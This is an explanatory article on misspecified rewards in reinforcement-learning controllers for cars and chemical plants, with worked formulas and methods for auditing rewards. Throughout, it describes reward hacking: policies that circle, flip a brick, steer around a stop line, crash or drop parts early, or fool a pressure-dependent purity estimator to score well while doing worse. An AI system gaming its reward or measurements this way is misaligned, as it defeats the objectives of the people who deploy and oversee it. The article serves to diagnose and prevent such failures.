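# Misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning for vehicle and manufacturing control, and how to audit them

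## What a reward signal does in a vehicle or factory controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A computer program tries actions, a formula called the *reward function* gives each result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total score. Engineers use it for cars, chemical plants and assembly robots, mostly when they can't specify the right action for every situation but think they can specify how to score the results. The trained controller, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, is called the *policy*.

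Training adjusts the policy only to raise its score. The *intended objective* is what the owner and the people affected want from the controller. It may include things that the reward function omits, so the reward is at best a stand-in for it, or a *proxy reward*. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour ranks higher. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that can result from this difference, in which the policy's score rises while its performance on the intended objective falls. A *reward audit* is a documented check of whether the reward function, and the policy trained on it, serve the intended objective.

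### One loop, two machines

In a car that has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, sensors deliver an *observation* ten times a second: the gap, the car's own speed, and how fast the gap is changing. The policy turns this into an *action*, here a command to accelerate or brake. A tenth of a second later, the car and traffic are in a new *state*, and the reward function gives the step a number. If the target gap is 40 metres, the function might subtract one point for each metre of error and two points for each metre per second squared of acceleration or braking, as a rough measure of discomfort. A car that is 46 metres behind and accelerates at 0.5 m/s² would then get −6 − 1 = −7 for that step.

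The controller of a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a plant separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, goes through the same loop more slowly. It might adjust two valves once a minute, one for waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and one for fresh steam. It would observe levels, temperatures and flows, and its reward would subtract points for a liquid level outside the permitted band, product outside specification, and steam use. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that a reinforcement-learning controller runs a column like this at an ENEOS Materials plant.

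The record of one run, states and actions in order, is a *trajectory*. Its score is the *return*, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write in the standard way as a discounted sum of the rewards r at each step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π), the average of G over the runs that π would produce. J ranks all possible policies from worst to best. Problems with rewards arise because a different reward formula usually ranks the policies differently.

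The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Its effect over a given time depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.25 per cent of its full value in the car, where a minute is 600 steps. In the column, a reward an hour away still counts for 55 per cent. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) is a teaching tool in which a program learns to cross a small grid to a goal. In its tests, training with γ = 0 never solved the task, while 0.5 and 0.95 both reached the best possible return.

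Each run, or *episode*, also has to end. The car's episode ends when it arrives, collides or runs out of time. The column doesn't stop by itself, so engineers divide its operation into episodes of, say, a day. No rewards are given after an episode ends, so when every reward is a penalty, ending early can improve the total. Suppose the car receives an average penalty of 4 points per step while following, and a collision ends the episode with a penalty of 1,000 points. Without discounting, a collision then scores better than following whenever more than 250 steps, or 25 seconds, remain. This unintended preference results from the combination of the penalties, the end condition and the step length.

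### The same formula under a wider search

Control engineers have long written cost functions and minimised them, and a reward is a cost multiplied by −1. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the equivalent terms in a table. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of formula, but its optimisation can reach a wider range of behaviours.

A conventional distance controller might set the acceleration to k₁ × (gap − 40) + k₂ × (rate at which the gap grows), with two positive gains for the engineer to tune. Beyond 100 metres the radar detects no vehicle, so there is no gap to measure. Suppose the programmer scores the error as zero in that case. This flaw does no harm when the same scoring is used to tune the conventional controller, because with any positive gains it speeds up when the gap grows. A neural network can attach any acceleration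 to any observation, so it can represent a policy that falls back at 5 metres per second until the vehicle ahead is out of range and then stays there. Falling back incurs a penalty of about 3,600 points over twelve seconds, and nothing after that. Ordinary following, at 4 points a step, incurs a penalty of 48,000 points over a twenty-minute drive.

This result also depends on the discount factor, which few people would count as part of the reward. The totals above are undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, falling back totals about −1,700 and following about −400, so following is the better choice and the hole is harmless again.

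According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to policies, showing that a misspecified proxy can correlate with the true objective over some range of policies without staying aligned with it everywhere. A narrow search may never leave that range, but a wide search for high scores has a good chance of doing so. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) documents cases in which the change in behaviour comes suddenly as the model grows.

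### Three faults that look like a bad reward

A misspecified reward is only one possible reason that a car tailgates or a column's product drifts out of specification. Training may have failed to maximise a good reward, the simulator may differ from the plant, or the policy may have learned the wrong objective from a correct reward. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and rewriting the reward formula won't solve any of them.

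Jueng's grid gives the clearest example of failed training. The program starts in one corner, and the goal in the opposite corner is worth +10. Each of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode, and every step gives −0.1. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the learned policy walked into a pit in all ten training runs, even though the edited reward still favoured the goal. With γ = 0.95, the eight-step route to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start, and the four-step route to a pit only about 4.0. Because the pit is nearer and ends the episode, the program hardly ever got far enough during training to learn what the goal was worth. With a pit reward of +20, the reward itself is wrong. The pit route is then worth 16.86, so the best possible policy heads for the pit, and the learned policy does the same in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of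 7.774. The learned behaviour looks identical in the +5 and +20 cases, and Jueng reports having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

The test is to compare the learned policy's return with the best return available under the reward as written. A computer can work out the best policy exactly on a grid of 25 cells, but not for a car in traffic. Engineers can often use a *reference policy* instead, meaning a controller that people already trust, such as the present one or a human driver. Engineers score its runs with the same formula under the same conditions. If the reference policy gets a higher return than the new policy, training has failed to find the better return available. If the new policy gets a higher return and engineers still judge its driving clearly worse, the formula ranks worse driving above better, and more training won't help. The comparison requires only the returns,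 but researchers often don't report them. Of eight driving papers in which Knox and colleagues found rewards for behaviour thought helpful rather than for outcomes, only three reported returns. In most of the eight, readers cannot tell how much the training algorithm and the reward each contributed to frequent collisions.

When a simulator differs from the plant, training optimises the policy for the simulator. A policy that benefits from a simulator error scores higher, so training selects for it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation and regard it as inevitable with powerful optimisers, even where the inaccuracies are minor. An auditor can detect it by running the same policy with the same reward formula in the simulator and on the plant, then comparing the returns. Aljalbout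 and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the absolute difference between the two expected returns, |J_sim − J_real|, and distinguish it from the *reality gap*, the difference between the two environments themselves. The distinction is useful because many policies transfer even though no simulator is exact. The sign of the difference in returns is also useful in an audit, since exploitation should make the simulated return higher than the real one.

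*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that ordinary accuracy checks are a poor substitute for this test. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published version on new data, and all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained inside 13 of them failed in a separate physics model. The recording Singh started from contains no falls, and a fall happens inside the simulator only when a second network predicts one, so a policy can learn little there about falling. The study covers one robot on flat ground and uses Singh's own hand-built physics model in place of real hardware, but it is still a good reason to measure policies as well as predictions.

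A controller can also fail when neither the reward nor the simulator is at fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still ran past enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same return throughout training, so training did not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

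An auditor can apply the same test to machines by breaking a coincidence that held throughout training, leaving the reward unchanged, and observing what the policy pursues. If the vehicle ahead always slowed with its brake lights on in training, the auditor can try one that slows by engine braking. If the column's feed was only ever cold in winter, the auditor can try a cold feed on a hot day. A policy that becomes incompetent in the new conditions has failed to generalise in the ordinary way, while one that competently pursues some other end has learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the same distinction by requiring that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In either case the written reward gives the bad run a low score, so the failure did not come from the formula rewarding that behaviour.

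These faults get mixed up in practice. A policy that learned the wrong behaviour also does worse on the road than in the simulator, so a performance gap is not enough to show that the simulator is at fault. Rebuilding the real situation in the simulator usually helps, because if the bad behaviour appears there too, the simulated physics is probably not the cause. A simulator error can also affect the reward, since the reward is calculated from simulated quantities. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists a "reward gap" beside the gaps in observation, action and dynamics, and attributes it partly to incomplete modelling of the task and partly to the effects of the other gaps. It helps an auditor to separate these two causes, because a better simulator fixes only the second.

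### Where companies train controllers this way in 2026

Most of the evidence on industrial use comes from company announcements, and the performance figures here are the companies' own.

In driving, the main development is *closed-loop* training. A model trained *open-loop* learns by comparing its output with recorded human driving, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. In closed-loop training, the model's braking and steering do change what happens next, and small errors can build up as they would on the road. NVIDIA offers carmakers and researchers free software for this, with a sample reward that weighs progress against collisions and leaving the road. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, calls closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning and describes separate systems that check the company's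 driving.

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, has described its training in more detail than most. *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model* says the company has been building PonyWorld since 2020 and already uses it in production, where it covers both training in the cloud and the model on board the vehicle. The training world needs a definition of good driving, accurate motion, and other road users who react to the car. Pony.ai considers the reactions most important, and argues that recordings of human drivers cannot supply them because people respond differently to a driverless car. It also warns that an inaccurate training world can teach the policy wrong behaviour, and can even make it perform worse than plain imitation of human drivers. The company says only that the reward "has to be learning based, not rule based". Its chief technology officer explains in KrASIA's *Why world models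 must do more than simulate* that a checklist of handwritten rules is too brittle to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and social coordination. That may well be right, but a learned reward is also a model with errors, which a policy can exploit too.

*Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving* (2026) announced an upgrade in April and a target of more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of the year. The on-board model now produces a structured statement of its intention with each action, and the system compares that intention with the outcome. It sorts failures into right intentions executed poorly, wrong intentions, and intentions that were wrong because simulated traffic had behaved unlike real traffic. In the last case, the system requests new recordings, for instance of certain junctions in low afternoon sun. In *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026),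 the company says that a differentiable version of its world model, which lets the algorithm calculate directly how to adjust each decision, makes training about ten times more efficient. The sorting resembles the tests above, but none of the published criteria covers whether the definition of good driving, which Pony.ai counts as part of its world model, ranked the outcomes correctly.

The evidence from factories is more mixed. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, says its robots use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to load and unload tablets at testing stations on a production line of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. It reports a success rate above 99 per cent and up to 310 units an hour. At the stated cycle of 19 to 20 seconds, one robot could complete only about 185 operations an hour, so the higher figure presumably covers several robots or several units at a time.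 The robots handle the tablets but do not assemble them. Physical Intelligence, an American company, reports that a policy improved by reinforcement learning assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory, though this is more a demonstration than a production record.

Much of this training takes place before the policy is deployed. The engineers then *freeze* the policy, leaving its network unchanged until they replace it. An auditor can therefore test exactly the network that will run, and the result holds until the next version arrives or the surroundings change. If a policy keeps learning in service, its reward function continues to shape its behaviour after release, and a drifting sensor or a loophole that never came up in testing can change what the machine does weeks later. Some robot makers are moving towards learning in service. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World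 Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) repeats the company's claim that its robots learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes, and Physical Intelligence says that its method for refining a single delicate skill, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, could run during deployment.

None of these announcements contains the formula of a reward in production use, and companies rarely publish one. Research papers are often incomplete too. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully specified the reward function, discount factor, end conditions and step length. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors to get the missing details.

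## How a written reward formula goes wrong

Some research teams publish their complete reward. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives every term of its driving reward, along with the discount factor, the step length and the conditions that end a run. A reader can work out a good deal about the likely behaviour from these before any training.

### A driving reward taken apart

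The reward trains a policy called DriveRL, which drives in a simulator and receives the exact positions of other road users. A second policy, which has only cameras, then learns to copy DriveRL's trajectories, so a fault in the reward can reach it too. DriveRL makes five decisions a second. At each step it receives

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ ÷ 110)

The term h is the penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, and d is 1 when such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise. The bonus g comes once, when the car first gets within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six q's are scores from 0 to 1 for lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A training run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so a whole run of perfect driving is worth 1 point before discounting. That gives a way to compare the terms:

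| Event | Reward | Same value in perfect driving |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect step | +0.009 | 0.2 seconds |
| Reaching the goal | +0.5 | 11 seconds |
| Collision | −1.0 | 22 seconds |
| Leaving the road | −2.0, adjusted for speed | 44 seconds |

The collision penalty is a flat 1 point, so touching a parked van at walking pace loses as many points as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The base penalty for leaving the road is twice as large. If a car can avoid a collision only by steering onto the verge, the collision therefore scores higher.

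Multiplying the six scores prevents a car from making up for tailgating by driving smoothly. But it makes the whole reward zero whenever one score is zero. If a car has to cross a lane marking to pass a parked lorry and scores zero for it, a violent manoeuvre earns the same as a gentle one.

The formula also has no term for progress. A car standing still in the middle of its lane probably gets close to the maximum on all six scores, which leaves the goal bonus as the only part of the reward that favors moving. The bonus seems to be enough in practice, since DriveRL scored at least 96.7 out of 100 for progress in all six test settings on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving.

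### Weights that set the wrong price

The weights in a reward formula may not look wrong on their own, but an engineer can check them by calculating how many points each response to a realistic event would lose. Suppose the reward for a distillation column subtracts 1 point for each tonne of steam and 0.1 points for each minute that the product is out of specification. When a cold feed arrives, the controller can use 3 extra tonnes of steam or let the product drift out of specification for 20 minutes. Using the steam loses 3 points and the drift only 2, so the best policy under this reward lets the product drift. At 0.2 points a minute, the drift would lose 4 points, so the best policy would use the steam.

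The effect of a weight on the trained policy is harder to predict. Wang, Zinat Matin and Delle Monache (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition*, simulated a road on which one automated car sets its speed so as to break up stop-and-go waves. The reward is a weighted sum of the lowest traffic flow anywhere on the road, the car's own speed and the negative of the variation in speed along the road. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, the average flow rose from 0.206 without control to 0.243, in the model's units. When the researchers raised the weight on the car's speed to 0.5 and lowered the one on variation to 0.3, the traffic behind the car oscillated more in places. They describe this setting as favouring flow, although the weight on flow in their formula was still 0.2.

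Between the two settings, the car's average speed fell from 0.268 to 0.244, although its own speed now counted for more. The average deviation in speed also fell, from 0.058 to 0.043, although steadiness now counted for less. If both policies were optimal for their own weights, and the table measures the same quantities as the reward, these two changes could not happen together. Training probably fell short in at least one case, so the weights may not be the only cause of the oscillation. Wang and colleagues link it partly to the randomness of the policy. A spread across repeated training runs would have helped to separate the two causes, but their table gives only one result per setting.

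### Outcomes left out, and outcomes counted twice

DriveRL's reward contains nothing about red lights. When the Xiaomi team added a term for them in a smaller side experiment, the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, counting only scenes in which the recorded human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The benchmark does not score red-light compliance, so a car that waits at a light presumably loses progress and gains nothing. An engineer who chose between the two policies by benchmark score would have kept the one that ran nearly twice as many red lights. The violation rate, a metric held out of the original training, revealed the difference.

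In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which copies of one policy control all the traffic. Several research groups have built on their reward, which has terms for goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, elapsed time and crossing a stop line at a red light. *Pictura* (2026) adds a penalty for exceeding the speed limit by more than 2 metres per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar formula without the stop-line term. Policies described as following GIGAFLOW may therefore be trained for different objectives.

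Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies of this kind on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they did not penalise crossing the line at either. When they tested a policy in the CARLA driving simulator, it often ran stop signs. They watched 117 of these violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to respond to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

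The collision penalty had apparently taught the policy to give way to vehicles it might hit, but not to respond to the sign itself. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy in 63 constructed encounters at junctions and roundabouts, its yielding changed in only one. An auditor can use the same test by removing an input that ought to matter and checking whether the behaviour changes.

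Reward formulas for factory control have similar omissions. A column reward with terms for levels, product quality and steam, but none for valve movement, does not penalize a policy that opens and closes both valves every minute. The resulting wear raises maintenance costs months later.

Double counting is easier to miss because each term looks sensible alone. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has one term for the distance covered along the lane in each step and another for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so on a straight lane both terms reward the same thing. Over a route of fixed length, without discounting, each term's total is the same whether the car drives fast or slowly. Together, the terms raise the value of covering ground relative to the crash penalty. An engineer who halves the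 distance coefficient to make the car more cautious will get less caution than expected, because the speed term still rewards covering ground.

The same overlap arises if a robot cell earns 1 point for each unit that passes inspection and loses 1 for each unit scrapped. Every unit either passes or is scrapped, so a defect lowers the total by 2 points compared with a pass. If the reward also includes a term for speed, the policy will work more slowly than the engineer intended.

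### The wrong quantity, or too small a part of the system

Sisask and colleagues penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to steer into the oncoming lane and drive around it. This reward hacking accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 violations the researchers inspected.

Most of the other 84 per cent came from a difference in definitions. CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. They also point out that Apple's policy hardly ever ran red lights, although they believe it was trained with a very similar reward. Evidently, a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole in its reward formula.

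In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to lift a toy brick and stack it on another. One of their rewards depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by turning the brick upside down instead of lifting it. A factory reward based on one coordinate of a part would have the same weakness.

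A reward can measure the right quantity but for too small a part of the system. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained a car to absorb the speed changes of the vehicle ahead. They foresaw that a car crawling at constant speed would be safe and smooth but would hold up everyone behind it, so they added a term for speed. The reward still measures only the car and the vehicle ahead of it, and the eight human-driven vehicles behind appear only in the evaluation. Oscillation in those vehicles' speeds fell by 8 to 28 per cent, so in this case the narrow reward worked reasonably well for the traffic behind.

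A controller rewarded for saving steam in one column can do so by passing on a colder product, which the next unit then has to heat. This lowers the column's metered energy use without lowering the site's energy bill. Short training runs cause a similar problem. Running a heat exchanger hotter may save fuel every day but clog the tubes within two months, and a training run that lasts a day will never include the cleaning.

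### Bonuses that speed up learning

If a policy earns reward only at the goal, it may get there so rarely in early training that it learns nothing. Engineers often add a *shaping reward*, a bonus meant to guide learning rather than measure a desired outcome. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes how this can fail. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

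Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

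[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on, leaving −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) after T steps. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the engineer makes the last term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. The bonuses therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some environments.

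A loop of three states, A, B and C, shows the difference. They are 3, 2 and 1 steps from a goal worth 10 points. From C, the policy can either enter the goal, which ends the run, or go back to A. The discount factor is 0.99, and the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal.

| Move | Bonus of 1 for getting closer | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.02 |
| B to C | 1 | 1.01 |
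| C to A | 0 | −1.97 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1.00 |

Without a bonus, going from A to the goal is worth 9.80 and going round the loop is worth 0. With the ordinary progress bonus, the goal route is worth 12.77 and endless looping is worth 67.0, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, the goal route is worth 12.80 and looping is worth 3.00. Both values are 3 points higher than with no bonus, which matches the derivation.

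The guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may not find. A reward that was wrong before the bonus was added is still wrong afterward.

Many bonuses in use don't have this form. The GIGAFLOW reward includes one for forward speed, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept because it sped up early learning and made the policies better at avoiding gridlock. The size of such a bonus is worth checking. In the Tartu version, a car moving along the road earns 0.00025 points a step, at ten steps a second, and reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. A car could collect the bonus by circling, but it would take 100 seconds to earn as much as it would from one waypoint. Xiaomi's team switched off its bonus for getting closer to the goal, so its reward doesn't need this check.

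### The discount and the end of the run

A reward formula does not fully specify a task without the discount factor and the end conditions. For the distance-keeping car, which makes ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of a reward a minute away to almost nothing. At DriveRL's five decisions a second, the same factor leaves about 5 per cent. An engineer who doubles the control rate without changing anything else therefore makes the policy far more short-sighted. To keep the old horizon, they must replace the discount factor with its square root, here about 0.995, and halve the rewards given at every step.

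Short-sightedness matters most when the policy has to wait. Suppose a car is at a red light, 10 seconds' drive from a goal worth 2 points. It makes ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, and the penalty for running the light is 0.5 points. The discounted value of the goal is 0.73 if the car goes now and 0.27 if it first waits 10 seconds. Waiting reduces the value by 0.46 points, slightly less than the penalty, so the best policy waits. A 30-second wait reduces it by 0.70 points, so the best policy runs the light.

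Cusumano-Towner and colleagues knew about this effect and limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. They report that the policy then also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. This solution is practical, but it depends on the training conditions. The formula may still score running a long red light above waiting, so a team that trained on realistic light timings could bring the problem back. The GIGAFLOW reward also has a small penalty for each time step, which the researchers switch off while the car is stationary, also to make the policy more patient.

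*MILER* (2026), a study of driving in unstructured environments, uses a discount of 1, so waiting does not in itself reduce the return. The stated purpose is to prevent hasty driving, but this choice makes training harder. The researchers also start with mild penalties for collisions and rough driving and raise them over the first 2 per cent of training, so that the policy doesn't settle on standing still before it has learned to drive.

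A penalty at every step can make a factory robot score higher by ending a run early, just as it made the distance-keeping car score higher by colliding. An assembly robot might lose 1 point a second until a part is in place, with the run also ending if it drops the part. A careful insertion that takes 20 seconds scores −20, and dropping the part after 2 seconds scores −2. Unless dropping the part carries an extra penalty of more than 18 points, the highest-scoring policy is to drop it.

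Rewards that are positive at every step have the reverse effect and discourage the agent from finishing. In DriveRL, driving perfectly forever is worth (1/110) ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 0.91 points. If reaching the goal ended the run, a car would gain 0.5 points by arriving and give up as much as 0.91. The best policy would then be to stop just outside the 1.5-metre circle and stay there. Xiaomi's rules avoid this by letting the run continue after the car arrives.

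Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018), in *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning*, end a car-following run at a collision, at the end of the road, or when the car stops for no good reason far behind the vehicle ahead. The last rule saves training time, but under a reward made up mostly of penalties, it would give the car another way to avoid further penalties, so stopping would need a penalty too. When a run ends only because its time is up, the GIGAFLOW and Tartu teams both add an estimate of the future reward, so that the time limit isn't treated as an event on the road.

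The speed term used by Jiang and colleagues is v* − max(0, v* − v), where v is the car's speed and v* the expected speed. They describe the first v* as encouragement to drive fast, but it is the same whatever the car does. It affects the ranking of policies only if some policies make the run longer than others, and then it rewards them for doing so. Another term is meant to penalise a car that is close to the car ahead and moving faster than it, but as printed, the term applies only when the car is moving slower. An auditor would need the program code to find out which version trained the policy.

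### Tuning a reward until the behaviour looks right

Jiang and colleagues set the weights of their four terms at 1, 1, 1 and 4 after what they call careful tuning. This is normal practice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed people who work with reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they used trial and error to design rewards. They write a reward, train a policy, watch it, and change the reward until the behaviour improves.

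This process fits the reward to the training algorithm as well as to the task. Booth and colleagues studied it on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The program can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the true reward is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The designer assigns a reward to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained policies on many such rewards, varying the algorithm and settings such as the learning rate, and compared the results by the true reward. Some rewards that worked well with one algorithm or setting worked badly with another. They found the same overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards for this task.

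The experts also tended to score each situation by how good it was, although training maximises the total score over a run. Suppose food and water are six steps apart, and the program has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A designer might give 1 point for a step on which it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Staying beside the water then earns about 0.36 points a step on average, and walking back and forth to eat earns about 0.13. The policy with the highest total therefore never eats, even though the scores rank the situations correctly.

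For vehicles and factories, this means that good behaviour from one trained policy is weak evidence for its reward. The reward may have a flaw that the algorithm did not find, and a better algorithm, or the same one with more computing power, may find it later. An auditor can retrain with another algorithm and other settings, then rank the policies by return and by a held-out metric. If the two rankings differ, the reward needs another look. It also helps to know how many versions of the reward the designers tried, because each was another chance to fit the reward to the algorithm.

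### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this design work. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) prompts a model to split the reward for a car in the racing game into separate functions, describe each in words, write the code and list the weights. This format lets an auditor log each term separately and see which one contributes most to a policy's reward, but it doesn't show which outcomes the reward leaves out.

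Published results for rewards written by language models are good on simulated robots. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward code for 29 tasks, and its rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of them. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023), generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Beating an expert's reward is easier than it seems, though, because of how experts design rewards.

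Eureka is also trial and error, but faster. The language model writes a batch of rewards, a training algorithm produces a policy from each, and the reward whose policy scores best on the task becomes the starting point for the next batch. This still risks fitting the reward to one algorithm and one simulator, and the loop tests far more candidates than a person would. If the task score omits something, such as red lights or valve wear, nothing in the selection favours a reward that includes it. A follow-up, *DrEureka* (2024), adds a safety instruction to the prompt because rewards selected for task success alone could lead to unnatural movements and overworked motors.

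In driving, some researchers score behaviour with a model instead of a written formula. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to rate driving. Adding two of its ratings, one of them for legality, to an existing rule-based reward improved safety across several driving policies but slightly reduced efficiency. The model can account for things the rules left out. But its exchange rates aren't written down as they are in Xiaomi's formula, so an auditor has to infer them from its scores.

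## How the measured reward departs from the real event

A correct reward formula can still favour the wrong behaviour, because its inputs come from instruments and software. In a distillation column, the penalty for bad product should depend on the product's impurity content. An analyser measures the impurity, an estimator fills in the values between measurements, a logging system stores them, and the reward code calculates the penalty from the log. A fault at any of these steps changes the reward without changing the product.

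### From the product to the penalty

| Step | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Drift | The analyser reads 2.0 per cent impurity when the product contains 2.3 |
| Sensor | Saturation | The steam meter stops at 10 tonnes an hour, so any steam above that is free |
| Sensor | Missed detection | The analyser samples every ten minutes and misses a five-minute disturbance |
| Estimator | Influence by the policy | A drop in pressure makes the product look purer |
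| Logging | Delay | A laboratory result arrives four hours after the plant made the product |
| Logging | Frozen value | The analyser fails and the log repeats its last good reading |
| Reward code | Wrong units | The code reads kilograms of steam as tonnes and charges 1,000 times too much |

Analyser drift does more harm under an optimised policy than under a cautious operator. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent impurity and purer product takes more steam. An optimised policy runs just inside the limit to save steam. If the analyser reads 0.3 points too low, the true impurity settles at 2.3 per cent, and all the product is off specification but the policy receives no penalty. An operator who keeps half a point of margin would still be within the limit.

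A constant error, such as a steam meter that always reads 1 tonne an hour too high, does not change the ranking of policies if every run has the same length. The ranking can change only when the error depends on what the policy does.

The purity estimator is a likely place for the measured reward to depart from the real event. Engineers often infer purity from temperature because a mixture's boiling temperature depends on its composition, but it also depends on pressure. At the top of a distillation column, purer product boils at a lower temperature, but lowering the pressure also lowers the boiling temperature of any product. A policy that can lower the pressure can therefore collect the reward for purity without making the product purer. Engineers can correct for pressure, but the correction relies on another sensor.

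Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives four hours late counts for only 9 per cent of its value, while the reward for saving steam counts in full. If the training run ends before the result arrives, the agent receives no penalty. The reward code should assign the penalty to the minute in which the plant made the product.

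### An inspection that misses four bad batches in ten

Suppose every off-specification batch costs a factory 10,000, but the reward subtracts 10,000 only for those that inspection catches. Inspection catches 60 per cent, so the expected penalty is 6,000 per off-specification batch. The policy can save 8,000 by shortening a curing step, but this puts the batch off specification. The shortcut raises the expected reward by 8,000 − 6,000 = 2,000, while the factory loses 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000.

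More generally, let B be the saving from a shortcut, L the real loss it causes, and p the probability that inspection catches it. The shortcut raises the reward while doing harm when

pL < B < L

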